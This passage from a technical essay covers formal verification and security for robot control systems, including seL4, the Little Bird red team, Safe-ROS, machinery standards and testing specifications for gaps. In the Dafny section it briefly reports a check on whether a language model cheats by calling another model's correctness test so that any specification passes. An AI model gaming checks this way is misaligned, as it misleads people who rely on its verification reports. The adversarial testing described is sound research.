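Klein and colleagues report that the proof about the initialiser covered a precise model of it, not its code, and that the proofs about generated communication code covered only one of the three kinds of connection. seL4's current overview of its proofs lists verified initialisation, but only for some configurations, so a robot maker has to check whether it covers the chosen processor and settings. seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they finished proving that property in 2009, but they did find small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code.

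Isolation restricts which software can send a message but not what the receiver does with it. If the navigation software may send to the limiter, the integrity proof allows that software to change the limiter's message buffer and thread state. Whether a message can make the wheels turn too fast depends on the limiter. So the engineers need both the kernel's proof that only the limiter can reach the motor interface and their own proof that the limiter keeps the wheels from turning too fast. Neither proof covers a maintenance port wired straight into the motor driver, because commands sent through that port bypass the computer running seL4.

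### The Unmanned Little Bird

The best-known test of this approach was on a full-size helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, in the HACMS program. In 2013, a red team of professional penetration testers attacked the original version, which its designers had built for safety but not security. The team gained enough access that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

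Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which handles the camera and communication with the ground. A separate flight computer flies the aircraft. Klein and colleagues describe the process using a simplified version of the system. The engineers first put all the existing software into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on seL4. This step alone made nothing safer, but it let them split the software into isolated parts. They then rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management software to run directly on seL4, and left the camera and Wi-Fi software on an ordinary Linux system in its own virtual machine. Only the cryptography component could pass commands to the flight computer, and it was supposed to pass only authenticated ones.

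For the second round, the red team received all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and full control of the camera's virtual machine, to simulate a successful attack on the old software. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus planted with a USB stick during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the pilot never touched the controls. The worst an attacker could do from the camera's virtual machine was send false data to the mission manager, so the mission manager has to check the data it receives.

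Much of the software had no proof of correctness. The engineers expected the Linux system to contain vulnerabilities. The network software was ordinary C code, but because the messages were encrypted, an attacker who took it over could not forge a command. The communication, cryptography and mission-management components used a language that rules out memory errors, but this does not show that they behaved correctly. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the safety of the helicopter was informal.

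The red team began inside the aircraft's computer with the full source code, a much harder test than an attack from outside, and its failure is striking compared with 2013. A better team might still succeed. The test is also weaker evidence about attackers who start elsewhere, such as at the ground station, which is the case DATUM's message rules address.

### One verified rule on an inspection robot

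In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a verified safety program to a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard software built on ROS, the predecessor of the framework that ROSClaw uses. The safety program enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

The version they verified is weaker:

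always (too_close ⇒ eventually stopped)

The verification tool could not express deadlines, so the researchers replaced "immediately" with "eventually". The obstacle condition and the stop condition also refer to entries in the program's own memory, which the researchers call beliefs. The proof shows that if the program has recorded that an obstacle is too close, it will at some point record that the robot has stopped.

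Another component, the interceptor, sits between the navigation software and the motors. While a stop request is active, it replaces every speed command with zero, and otherwise it passes commands on unchanged. Benjumea and colleagues proved that a model of the interceptor behaves this way, but the robot runs a version written in Python. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time one came within the threshold.

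They designed the system to catch errors by the navigation software, not to resist attackers, and it is useful for that purpose. Against someone who can send messages on the robot's network, the one requirement leaves several routes open, because this version of ROS does not by default check who sent a message:

- The attacker sends false laser readings, so the program never records that an obstacle is too close.
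- The attacker sends speed commands to the motors directly, without passing through the interceptor.
- The attacker cancels the stop. In the verified model, the latest message on the stop channel switches the request on or off, so a forged "off" lets the navigation software drive again.

The false readings and the forged "off" leave every proved statement true. The interceptor does what the proof requires when nobody has requested a stop. A necessary condition for motion would be stronger, for example that the motors receive a nonzero speed only if the safety program has a recent reading showing the way is clear.

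The safety program and the navigation software also run on the same computer, under the same unverified operating system, and use the same laser sensor. Anyone who takes over that computer controls both programs, so they form a single trust domain. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should use separate computers and redundant sensors.

Even without an attacker on the network, 5 cm may be too little. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving at about 0.32 m/s or less, and any message delay lowers that maximum speed. The researchers also point out that stopping is not always safe, because the robot may come to rest beside something hazardous.

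### What standards and law require

Standards for industrial machines now also cover deliberate interference, but in more general terms. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was the first since 2011. It added cybersecurity requirements, but only for issues that affect the robot's safety. The standard covers machines such as welding and assembly arms, while driverless warehouse vehicles come under ISO 3691-4.

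IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, is more specific about the attacker. The operator divides a plant into zones with similar security needs, lists the channels between them and gives each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 assumes a deliberate attacker with simple means and general skills. Level 3 assumes sophisticated means and knowledge of control systems, and level 4 adds extensive resources and strong motivation. A coalition analysis would treat two zones as a single trust domain if one contractor held the passwords to both.

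At level 4, a control system has to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process, which is the idea behind requiring both U and S. From level 3 upward, it also has to support an override that lets a supervisor temporarily lift a user's normal limits. An override may be necessary in an emergency, but it is another route, so the analyst has to include it.

In Europe, some of this will soon be law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has provisions that match most of the warehouse robot's routes:

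- Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. This covers the maintenance connection.
- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that a machine's safety depends on and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. This covers the firmware and v_max.
- Operators must not be able to change settings where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This also covers v_max.
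- Control systems must withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". This could cover the forged signal.

A machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its safety software, legitimate or not. That evidence would help show who replaced the limiter, but it would not stop them. It is less clear whether the rule on malicious attempts covers the firmware signer, because that rule is limited to third parties and the signer may work for the manufacturer. The rule on intentional corruption is not limited to third parties. These provisions do not require the manufacturer to work out which parties could cause a dangerous action together, and words like "adequately" leave much to judgment.

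A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to supply the detail. DIN's *Safety of Machinery* describes the standard's scope as preventing accidental and intentional corruption, through hardware, software or data, that could make a machine hazardous. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the standards bodies were aiming to publish it in October 2026. The timing affects who checks one group of higher-risk machines. Manufacturers can certify these machines themselves only if they fully apply official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise an independent body has to assess them.

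The regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. In January 2026, industry associations asked the Commission to delay the cybersecurity provisions, arguing in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) that the standards would arrive too late. They wanted the date to match that of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products whose main obligations start on December 11, 2027. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports their estimate that compliance would cost more than a million euros per platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay, arguing that manufacturers had known about the dangers of remote access for years and that those who had done nothing so far would not use the extra time.

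The Commission said in April 2026 that it did not foresee a delay. The EU amended the regulation in July, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August, still gives January 20, 2027 as the starting date. The amendment concerns machines whose safety functions use AI. A further legal act, due by August 2, 2028, will move their technical requirements from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation.

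## How can one test whether a specification says enough?

The warehouse robot's engineers may still have missed a condition. To look for one, they can search for a program that satisfies the specification and still does something nobody wants. If they find such a program, the specification lacks a condition, and they can usually tell from the program which one.

Suppose a specification for a sorting program f requires only that the output be in increasing order, for every input list l:

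sorted(f(l))

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The obvious repair is to require the output to have the same elements as the input. That excludes the empty list but needs careful wording. Given 2, 2, 1, a program could return 1, 2, which has every value in the input and no others but has lost a 2. Each element has to appear the same number of times, so the output has to be a permutation of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the full specification:

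permutation(f(l), l) and sorted(f(l))

No wrong output satisfies both conditions, because a list of numbers has only one increasing order. But the specification covers only the output, so in most programming languages a program could satisfy it and also send a copy of the list to a stranger. Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq, prevents this because its functions can only compute a result.

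### Vacuity and coverage

Hardware engineers automated similar tests in the 1990s. One detects vacuity, where a design satisfies a condition for a trivial reason. For example, a design satisfies "every request is eventually granted" if nobody ever sends a request. The test replaces "eventually granted" with "false", which turns the condition into "no request ever occurs". If the design satisfies that too, it satisfies the original condition only vacuously.

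The other test, coverage, changes the design instead of the condition. *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, by Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, builds on a 1999 method that flips one signal in one state of a verified design and then repeats the verification. If the condition now fails, it covers that signal in that state. If it still holds, the specification may be incomplete, or part of the design may be redundant.

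If the engineers change the robot's limiter to pass on the larger of the requested speed and v_max instead of the smaller, the proof fails, so the condition covers that choice. The proof still succeeds if they make the limiter output zero whenever nobody is near, so the condition does not cover what the limiter does in an empty aisle.

Deleting part of a design requires a different check, because a condition on everything a design does will still hold when the design does less. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, a 2003 paper by the same three researchers, therefore tests whether the condition has become vacuous. For example, suppose each grant to one user must be followed by a grant to another. Deleting the state that gives the first user a grant leaves the condition true, but only because there is no longer a grant to follow. This is evidence that the condition depended on the deleted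 state.

Changing one element at a time can also mislead. Suppose a condition requires at least one of three sensors to report a person, and all three do. Disabling any one sensor leaves the condition true, so the test would mark all three as uncovered, even though the third is essential once the other two are disabled. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes this weakness and a remedy, which is to count an element as relevant if changing it would break the condition after some combination of other changes.

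Software tools have mostly adopted the easier of the two tests. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* reports that most techniques for finding faulty specifications look only for vacuous proofs. The verification tool Certora adds the statement "assert false" to each rule. If the verifier accepts it, the rule's assumptions contradict each other, so the rule checks nothing. Certora's documentation describes this check as useful but not a good measure of coverage.

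*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) applies mutations to programs that language models wrote and verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One model writes the specification and another writes the program. The paper also checks whether the second model cheats by having its program call the first model's test for a correct answer. A program can satisfy any specification this way, and the proof then succeeds even if the second model has not worked out the rules itself.

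### Attacking the specifications of real software

Mechanical changes are a crude way to find a wrong program. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write wrong programs on purpose. The researchers started with 500 real bug reports from Python projects, each with a known correct fix and a set of hidden tests, and later added 266 larger tasks. Agents that could see the fix wrote specifications of the correct behavior. Each formal specification had to accept a model of the fixed code, reject a model of the buggy code, and reject most single-operator changes to the fixed code. Across both sets of tasks, the verifiers rejected 25,163 of these changed programs and accepted 211, a rejection rate of 99.17 percent.

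An attacking agent, which could not see the fix, then tried to write a program that the verifier would accept but a reader of the bug report would call wrong. A program the verifier accepted might still be a correct solution written in an unexpected way, so the researchers turned it into a real patch and ran the hidden tests. If the patch failed them, the specification had a gap.

The paper lists all twenty attempts on one specification, which concerned a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. After deleting a record from the database, Django was supposed to clear the matching object's identifier in memory, but in one case it didn't. The verifier rejected 18 of the programs. Of these, one skipped the clearing, another reported that the database had refused the deletion without sending it the request, and a third did the job and then looped forever. Another program could not be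 translated into a form the verifier could check. The verifier accepted the remaining program, which cleared the identifier before the deletion and restored it if the database refused. Applied as a patch, this program passed all 41 tests, so the specification correctly allowed it.

An earlier version of this specification accepted two wrong programs. Both read the database's records of past deletions. In reality, doing so would take an extra query, which this part of Django must not make. Ma and colleagues rewrote the specification so that the program has no permission to read those records, as in a capability system. This also rules out variants nobody has tried, which adding a condition against each of the two programs might not have done.

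In the final round, 2,997 specifications withstood the attacks, two broke and two gave inconclusive results. Ma and colleagues left those four out of the release. The success rate is less remarkable than it looks, because specifications that broke under earlier attacks had been sent back for repair. Also, about a quarter of the specifications were written in structured English, which no verifier can check.

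Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to write a specification from the bug report and the code, without seeing the fix. Between 46.0 and 61.4 percent of its specifications passed the audit, depending on the verification language. Only about 4 percent failed because a buggy program could satisfy the conditions on the functions they modeled. The most common problem, in 42.5 percent, was leaving out part of the behavior the bug report required.

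For example, a date field in Django crashed when a user entered an enormous year. The correct fix returns the text "0-0-0", which the form rejects as an invalid date. The agent's specification had only two outcomes, "valid date" and "fallback", and did not model the text. The agent's patch stopped the crash but returned a false date containing the enormous year. The verifier accepted the agent's model on the first attempt, but the patch failed the hidden tests. An attacker who could only vary programs within that model would not have found the gap, because the right text and the wrong text are both "fallback" in it.

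In a separate run, the model wrote a similar specification and three auditing agents found the omission. However, the agents had the correct fix and the names of the hidden tests, which designers of a new machine do not have.

Giving Opus 4.8 a correct specification raised the share of the 500 tasks it solved from 85.0 to about 95 percent, but having it write its own did not help. The hidden tests were also too lenient. When auditors searched for inputs on which the patches written without a specification gave wrong results, the share that passed fell from 85.0 to 58.2 percent. Ma and colleagues say this overturned about a quarter of the patches that had passed, but the drop of 26.8 points is nearly a third of 85.0.

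### Why correcting a program can hide the gap

Coding agents usually improve a program by running it, reading the errors and fixing them. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, tested whether this hampers the search for gaps. The study used 12 programming-contest tasks with specifications for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. Agrawal deleted or weakened one condition in each specification, then asked four language models for a program that satisfied the rest but gave wrong answers. A program counted as evidence of the gap only if it met four conditions:

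- The verifier accepts it under the weakened specification.
- The verifier rejects it once the original condition is back.
- It compiles and runs.
- It gives a wrong answer in at least one official test case.

Every method had three attempts per search, and the harness chose the most promising program from the three.

| How the model made its three attempts | Searches that exposed the gap (of 144) |
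|---|---|
| Independently, with no feedback | 85 (59.0%) |
| By revising, with the feedback fields left blank | 71 (49.3%) |
| By revising, with compiler, verifier and test results | 39 (27.1%) |
| By revising, after judging its own previous attempt | 34 (23.6%) |

Feedback cut the success rate by more than half. In this search, a wrong program that the verifier accepts shows that the specification is missing a condition. A model that receives a list of failed tests may correct the program, and a correct program is not evidence of the gap. The success rate fell even though the prompts still asked for a wrong program and suggested keeping a failure once the verifier had accepted it.

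The blank-feedback method used the same revision format as the method with real results but exposed 32 more gaps, so most of the difference came from the content of the feedback. Some of the difference arose because searches with feedback produced many more answers with broken syntax. After an automatic syntax repair, the success rates were 63.2 percent without feedback and 36.1 percent with it.

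Agrawal's remedy is to separate the search from the checking and repair. The model searches without feedback and chooses a wrong program, which the harness freezes before anyone checks it against the four conditions and repairs the specification. A new run of this method also exposed 85 gaps, as one would expect, because it searches in the same way as the independent attempts. The separation only prevents anyone from correcting the evidence before using it.

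The frozen programs helped repair specifications. In a second experiment with 16 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote three programs for each specification. Under the weakened specifications, 42 of 48 programs passed verification, but only 14 still passed with the original condition restored. With specifications repaired from the frozen programs, 39 of 48 succeeded. The count was 30 when the repairs used programs from the feedback method, and 44 with the original specifications.

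These results may not generalize. The effect did not appear in tests with Dafny or Lean, and in Lean the phase-separated method did worst, solving 8 of 48 cases while the feedback method solved 14. The tasks were also small, and Agrawal had planted the gaps. In seven of the 12 tasks, the deletion removed every condition on the output, so a program that always returned 0 might satisfy what remained. A real gap is harder to confirm because nobody has the missing condition to restore. Still, saving the wrong program before correcting anything takes almost no effort.

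### Asking for more than the design promises

One can also write additional security conditions and check whether the design fails them. *Assertain* (Tarek, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this for hardware, using a public catalogue of known weaknesses. The tool looks up the weaknesses typical of the type of circuit and those associated with the threats the user names. For each weakness on both lists, a language model reads the circuit's code and writes assertions, which are conditions on its signals that a verifier can check. A second pass removes any assertion that names a signal the circuit does not have.

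On 11 designs, Assertain produced 395 correct assertions and detected 89 architectural flaws. Used alone, GPT-5, which Assertain uses to write its assertions, produced 245 correct assertions and detected 53 flaws.

Some of the assertions are supposed to fail. In a password-checking circuit, one assertion required the circuit to ignore a verification signal that lasted only one clock cycle. The circuit accepted any such signal, so a brief electrical glitch could trigger authentication. The circuit was working as designed, because resisting glitches had never been a requirement. An engineer who assumed the design was correct would probably have discarded the assertion as a mistake.

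It is sometimes right to discard a failed assertion. One of the generated assertions requires a debugging interface to return one of two fixed numbers whenever it is active, which would prevent leaks but also make the interface useless for reading anything. Somebody therefore has to judge whether each failure comes from a missing protection or an unreasonable requirement. The catalogue helps with weaknesses that engineers have seen before, but is less likely to help with a danger specific to one machine.

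Another assertion, for a processor's debugging module, comes closer to a condition on authority. It allows a request to the processor core only if a valid, error-free update from the debugger came just before it. This is the same "only if" form as the necessary conditions for the bank account. The assertion would expose a fault that let something else inside the module trigger the request, but not a second debugging port with its own wires to the core, because it covers only this module's request signal.

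### Changing the surroundings instead of the program

Each of these tests works within an interface that someone has already described. Assertain can refer only to signals in the code it receives. Agrawal's prompts allowed only an expression that computes a value, with no input or output and no unsafe code. In SWE-Proof, 22 of the 266 larger tasks had no usable formal specification, because the fix changed something other than a computed value, such as a function's name or its effect on files.

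Chockler and colleagues deliberately excluded input signals from coverage. The environment sets those signals, so the proof has to hold for all their values. For the limiter, the test therefore doesn't check whether "person near" is true or who sets v_max.

An agent attacking the limiter's specification would see three inputs (the requested speed, the "person near" signal and v_max) and one output. It would quickly find the program that never lets the robot move. It might also notice that v_max could be 2.0, because v_max appears in the condition. But it could not propose using the maintenance connection, because no program limited to those inputs and that output can use it. DAM's *Adversarial Testing*, the test plan for a robot safety layer, has a similar limit. Its four threats all concern how the guards handle a command, so none covers a command that bypasses them.

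SIREN and the fuzzing of agent skills vary the requests instead of the program, but they too use the ordinary channel for requests. A test aimed at authority would keep the program P and its specification S, and vary the surroundings E:

| Test | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Attack on the program | A program P′ that satisfies S and does harm |
| Attack on authority | Surroundings E in which P satisfies S and harm still occurs |

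The surroundings include every connection, every stored setting, the software each party can install, and the messages each party can forge or withhold. The analyst would change these one at a time and then in combination, much as coverage testing changes a circuit. After each change, the analyst would check whether the harm is possible and whether any stated condition fails. The specification has a gap if some party could make a change that allows the harm while every condition still holds.

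Take the four requirements for the warehouse robot. If the analyst adds a second sender of motor commands, the first requirement fails, as it should. If the analyst makes v_max adjustable over the network, the second fails. But suppose the motor driver also stores the diameter of the wheels, d, which it uses to convert a speed v into a rate of rotation:

turns per second = v / (πd)

If somebody changes the stored diameter to a quarter of the true one, the wheels turn four times as fast as they should. When the limiter commands 0.5 m/s, the robot moves at 2.0 m/s. All four requirements still hold, since the command came from the limiter, v_max has not changed, the sensor works and nobody has installed new firmware. The engineers had assumed that the wheels would turn no faster than commanded, but had not asked who could make them turn faster. They could close the gap by making the diameter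 part of the signed firmware, as they did with v_max.

In *Vero*, a benchmark of verified software, changing something supplied from outside a program exposed a missing condition. The specifications for a key-value store, a simple kind of database, relied on a comparison function supplied by someone else to order the keys. *Vero* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 supplied a hostile comparison function and proved that no program could satisfy three of the specifications, because they did not require the function to follow the rules of ordering. These specifications demanded too much instead of too little, but the fault was still an unstated assumption about what an outsider provides. The audit that found this problem confirmed 38 specification defects in 9 of the 43 released projects.

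For autonomous vehicles, Hollander recommends simulations that mix many kinds of circumstances, such as weather, road layout, equipment faults and other drivers' behavior, without exploring any one of them in depth. One of his examples is a collision between a Cruise self-driving car and a fire truck that was running a red light on the wrong side of the road. Testers could also vary what an attacker controls, for instance by giving a simulated attacker the maintenance account in one run, and the sensor network and a stored setting in the next.

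## Can anyone show that no route has been left out?

Varying the robot's surroundings exposed the stored wheel diameter, but a test that finds nothing is weak evidence, because the analyst may not have tried the right change. A proof that no further route exists would be much better, but it would need a way to work out everything that follows from a known set of access rules, and some assurance that the set includes every rule and connection.

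### No algorithm works for every system

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes access control as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The system's designers also write a fixed set of commands. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if so, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it.

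The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can add a particular right to a cell that did not contain it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every system.

Their proof uses Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to turn any such machine into an access-control system:

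- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, which belongs to the subject at the machine's position on the tape.
- Each rule of the machine becomes one or two commands that replace the old symbol and state with the new ones. If the machine moves onto unused tape, the command creates a new subject.

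The table then goes through the same steps as the machine, and the right that represents the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that solved the safety question would also solve the question about Turing machines, which is impossible.

This theorem is about whether a right can appear anywhere in the table, but an engineer usually wants to know whether a particular party can get a right over a particular object. Tripunitara and Li proved in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that no algorithm can answer that question for every system either.

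The question becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. Such a command cannot create a subject and give it a right in the same step, so new subjects are interchangeable and the search needs to consider very few of them. This limits the length of the shortest sequence that leaks the right. The original proof of this limit ignored the possibility that a party loses a right and regains it, but Tripunitara and Li found and repaired the mistake. These systems are not very realistic, as Harrison and colleagues admitted, because even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two operations.

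The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, because the table then has a finite number of possible states. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle the question is decidable for them too. However, the problem is complete for polynomial space, so the time needed to solve it probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that can decide whether any given system is safe, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular robot is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, and that they would simply have to consider restricted or individual cases.

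### Three parties and a speed setting

The take-grant model makes the question easy by fixing the commands in advance. It represents parties and objects as points, and rights as arrows between them. A party can change the arrows in only four ways:

- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
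- Create: x can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it has.

*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) shows that an algorithm can answer the safety question for this kind of model in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the parties can create any number of new points. The general problem is hard because designers can write their own commands, not because of size alone.

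Suppose a warehouse manager has the right to change the robot's speed setting, v_max. A technician can reset the manager's password, which amounts to a take right over the manager. The technician also has the grant right over a contractor, who has no rights of their own. The contractor can get control of v_max in two steps:

1. The technician grants the contractor the take right over the manager.
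2. The contractor takes the right to change v_max from the manager.

The manager has done nothing. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop calls this stealing a right, because somebody new obtained it without any of its original holders granting it.

Now suppose the manager has the take right over the technician instead, and the technician has none over the manager. It looks as if rights can only move toward the manager, but if the two cooperate they can move the other way:

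1. The technician creates a new object n and has take and grant rights over it.
2. The manager takes the grant right over n from the technician.
3. The manager grants n the right to change v_max.
4. The technician takes that right from n, and can then grant it to the contractor.

Among active parties who all cooperate, the direction of the take and grant arrows therefore does not matter, and a right can reach anyone connected to its holder by a chain of these arrows. This is why the algorithm can be so fast. (The conditions are stricter if the chain passes through passive objects such as files.) But the contractor can no longer steal the right, because nobody has a take right over the manager. Bishop gives a separate test for theft, which also runs in linear time. For the warehouse, it shows whether an attack needs the manager's help.

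The rules for taking and granting cover permission, not authority. Bishop adds rules for tracing information that one party reads and passes on to another. But the model still contains only the arrows that somebody has drawn. If nobody draws the maintenance connection, the algorithm correctly reports that the graph has no path from the contractor to the motor driver, even though the contractor can still plug in a laptop. This omission has nothing to do with undecidability, and a better algorithm would not correct it.

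### Why a list of rules cannot show that it is complete

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Engines*, examined this problem in policy engines, programs that decide whether a set of rules permits a request. They work at Havenlon, the company behind the signing device. In their example, an action c needs the consent of two independent authorities. The first authority's rules, p_A, allow the action, and the second authority's rules, p_B, forbid it. By mistake or through an attack, the system gives the engine only p_A, so

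Eval(c, {p_A}) = ALLOW

The engine has made no error, because the rules it received allow the action. Wang and colleagues propose getting the list of required authorities from an independent source rather than from the rules the system loaded. A request is then eligible only if the decision used the correct version of every required authority's rules and applied them to the exact action that will follow. They call this binding completeness.

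The independent list may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues describe two worlds in which the accepted list names only the first authority. The list is correct in one world, but in the other a second authority also has a rightful claim to be consulted, which nobody has recorded. A verifier that has only the list must give the same answer in both worlds, so if it answers "complete", it is wrong in the second. A digital signature does not help, since it shows who issued the list but not whether they left anything out. Wang and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that the list is adequate.

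The same argument applies to an inventory of connections. Two warehouses may have identical inventory files even though only one warehouse's robot has a maintenance port, and no program that reads only the file can tell them apart. Someone can still check whether the inventory is complete by opening the casing, tracing the wires, scanning the network and asking the manufacturer about debugging modes. This outside evidence makes the inventory more credible, and how much more depends on how thorough the search was.

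Wang and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they tested their approach on 72 scenarios with two existing policy engines. A later review, outside those scenarios, found that the checking component could still admit a payment request that was valid except for a missing field naming the target member. They had also written a separate reference program to compare with the checking component, but it had the same defect, so the two agreed.

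### Proving something about every possible program

Instead of listing the programs an attacker might run, engineers can try to prove a limit that holds for all of them. A component P is robustly safe if it never does anything forbidden, whatever other code C runs alongside it:

for every C and every run m of C with P, m contains no forbidden event

The necessary conditions for the bank account had this form, since they covered every program a thief might write. But their proofs relied on a language that keeps a program's data private. Most control software is written in C, where a single memory error can let an attacker read or change anything in the program.

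*SECOMP* (Thibault, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by extending CompCert, the verified C compiler. CompCert's theorem guarantees nothing about a program once a memory error or other undefined behavior occurs in any part of it. SECOMP lets programmers divide a program into compartments. Each compartment has its own memory and a list of the procedures it offers to others and those it may call. Compartments can pass each other only simple values such as numbers, not pointers. If one compartment commits undefined behavior, an attacker may control it completely from then on, but can affect the others only through the listed procedures.

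The formal property, robust safety preservation, guarantees that any attack on the compiled program's safety properties could also be carried out in the C source by a compartment that has the same interface and commits no undefined behavior. To prove this, the researchers take a finite record of an attack on the compiled program and construct a C program that behaves the same way, using a count of the events so far to select the next one. They then show that this program can replace the attacker's code without changing the record. Programmers can therefore look for these attacks in the source and ignore tricks that are possible only in machine code.

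The proof also exposed a route that nobody had listed. When a procedure has many arguments, the compiler stores some of them on the stack, an area of memory for calls in progress. A malicious caller could have waited until its own code was called back, then secretly changed the arguments of the earlier call. The researchers could not complete the proof until they protected those arguments.

On the warehouse robot, the navigation software and the limiter could be separate compartments, with the limiter offering a single procedure for requesting a speed. An attacker who took over the navigation software could request any number, but the limiter would still apply its rule. If the limiter also offered a procedure for setting v_max, the attacker could call that too, and SECOMP's guarantee would still hold. Engineers still have to decide which procedures are safe to offer, but they are choosing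 from a finite list.

SECOMP's proof ends at a form of assembly code in which compartments are isolated by definition. The part of the compiler that would enforce this isolation on a real processor is unverified. When the paper appeared, the researchers had completed the main steps in the proof assistant but had not yet joined them into a single machine-checked theorem. They had also tested, but not proved, the assumption that the compiler can process the C programs constructed from attacks.

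### Processors that limit their own software

CHERI, a family of processor designs, can provide that kind of isolation in hardware. It replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities, which also specify the range of memory a program may use and what it may do there. A program with a capability for addresses 1000 to 1999 can make a smaller one for 1200 to 1299, but not a larger one for 1000 to 2999. Each capability has a hidden tag bit that the hardware clears if anything overwrites the capability with ordinary data. If a program writes the bits of a valid capability as ordinary data, the processor therefore will not accept the result as a capability.

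Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues, in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*, proved in 2022 that this works for the whole instruction set of Morello, Arm's CHERI prototype. During normal execution from a state s to a later state s′,

reachable(s′) ⊆ reachable(s)

where reachable(s) is the set of capabilities the running code can obtain in state s. The instruction set's official definition has 62,000 lines, so the team did not reason about whole programs directly. They identified four properties of single instructions, for example that an instruction may store only capabilities it could derive from those already available to it. They proved that the four properties together imply the result for any sequence of instructions, and then checked Morello's instructions against them. The main proof took about 24 person-months, and the work revealed several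 bugs before Arm finalized the design.

Normal execution ends when code calls into another component. The caller can have a sealed capability, which lets it jump to an entry point the other component has chosen but not read or write memory. The processor then gives the running code the other component's capabilities, so the reachable set may grow. On the robot, the navigation software could call the limiter this way without having a capability for the motor interface. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) extends the proof past such calls for one example component and shows that the component stays protected while arbitrary untrusted code runs around it.

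Programmers who want to rely on a processor's protection need to combine it with proofs about their own code. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (Huyghebaert, Keuchel and colleagues, 2023) proposed the universal contract for this purpose. An ordinary contract guarantees that if one condition holds before a particular program runs, another will hold afterward. A universal contract guarantees this for any program, based on the limits the processor enforces. Engineers prove ordinary contracts for the code they trust, use the universal contract for everything else, and combine them into a result about the whole system.

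They tried this on RISC-V, an open instruction set with an optional feature that restricts which areas of memory ordinary programs may use. Only code at the processor's highest privilege level can change those restrictions. The researchers verified a tiny kernel that uses them to protect its private data. Beyond the universal contract, the proof needed no information about the untrusted program that the kernel starts. If the processor's designers later add an instruction, they can check whether the contract still holds, just as developers must recheck the bank account after adding an operation.

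All these bounds depend on hardware that behaves as its model describes:

| Bound | What the proof assumes about the hardware | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| SECOMP | Something below the assembly code keeps compartments apart | Faults in the operating system or libraries that carry out system calls |
| Morello | The chip follows the instruction set, and the mapping of memory addresses stays fixed | Timing and power leaks, interaction between processor cores |
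| Universal contract for RISC-V | The processor follows a slightly simplified instruction set, with two protected memory areas and no virtual memory | Side channels, and secrecy in general |

Researchers have started to address some of these gaps. *VeriCHERI* (2024) checks a weaker version of the CHERI property on the detailed hardware design used to produce a chip, but a proof about one design does not carry over to another. *SCHERI* (2026) deals with leaks that arise when a CHERI processor executes instructions ahead of time.

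Physical access is harder to include in the model. Bauereiss and colleagues assume that nobody has connected an external debugger and that the privileged instructions for creating capabilities are off, because either can defeat the protection. The other two models also describe only what instructions can do, so they do not cover an attacker who alters memory electrically or replaces the chip. Even a perfect CHERI processor, like seL4, would leave the warehouse robot's maintenance port open.

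### Does an ordinary proof already keep attackers out?

There is also an argument that a correctness proof excludes many attacks without special hardware, even if its specification never mentions them. It has three premises:

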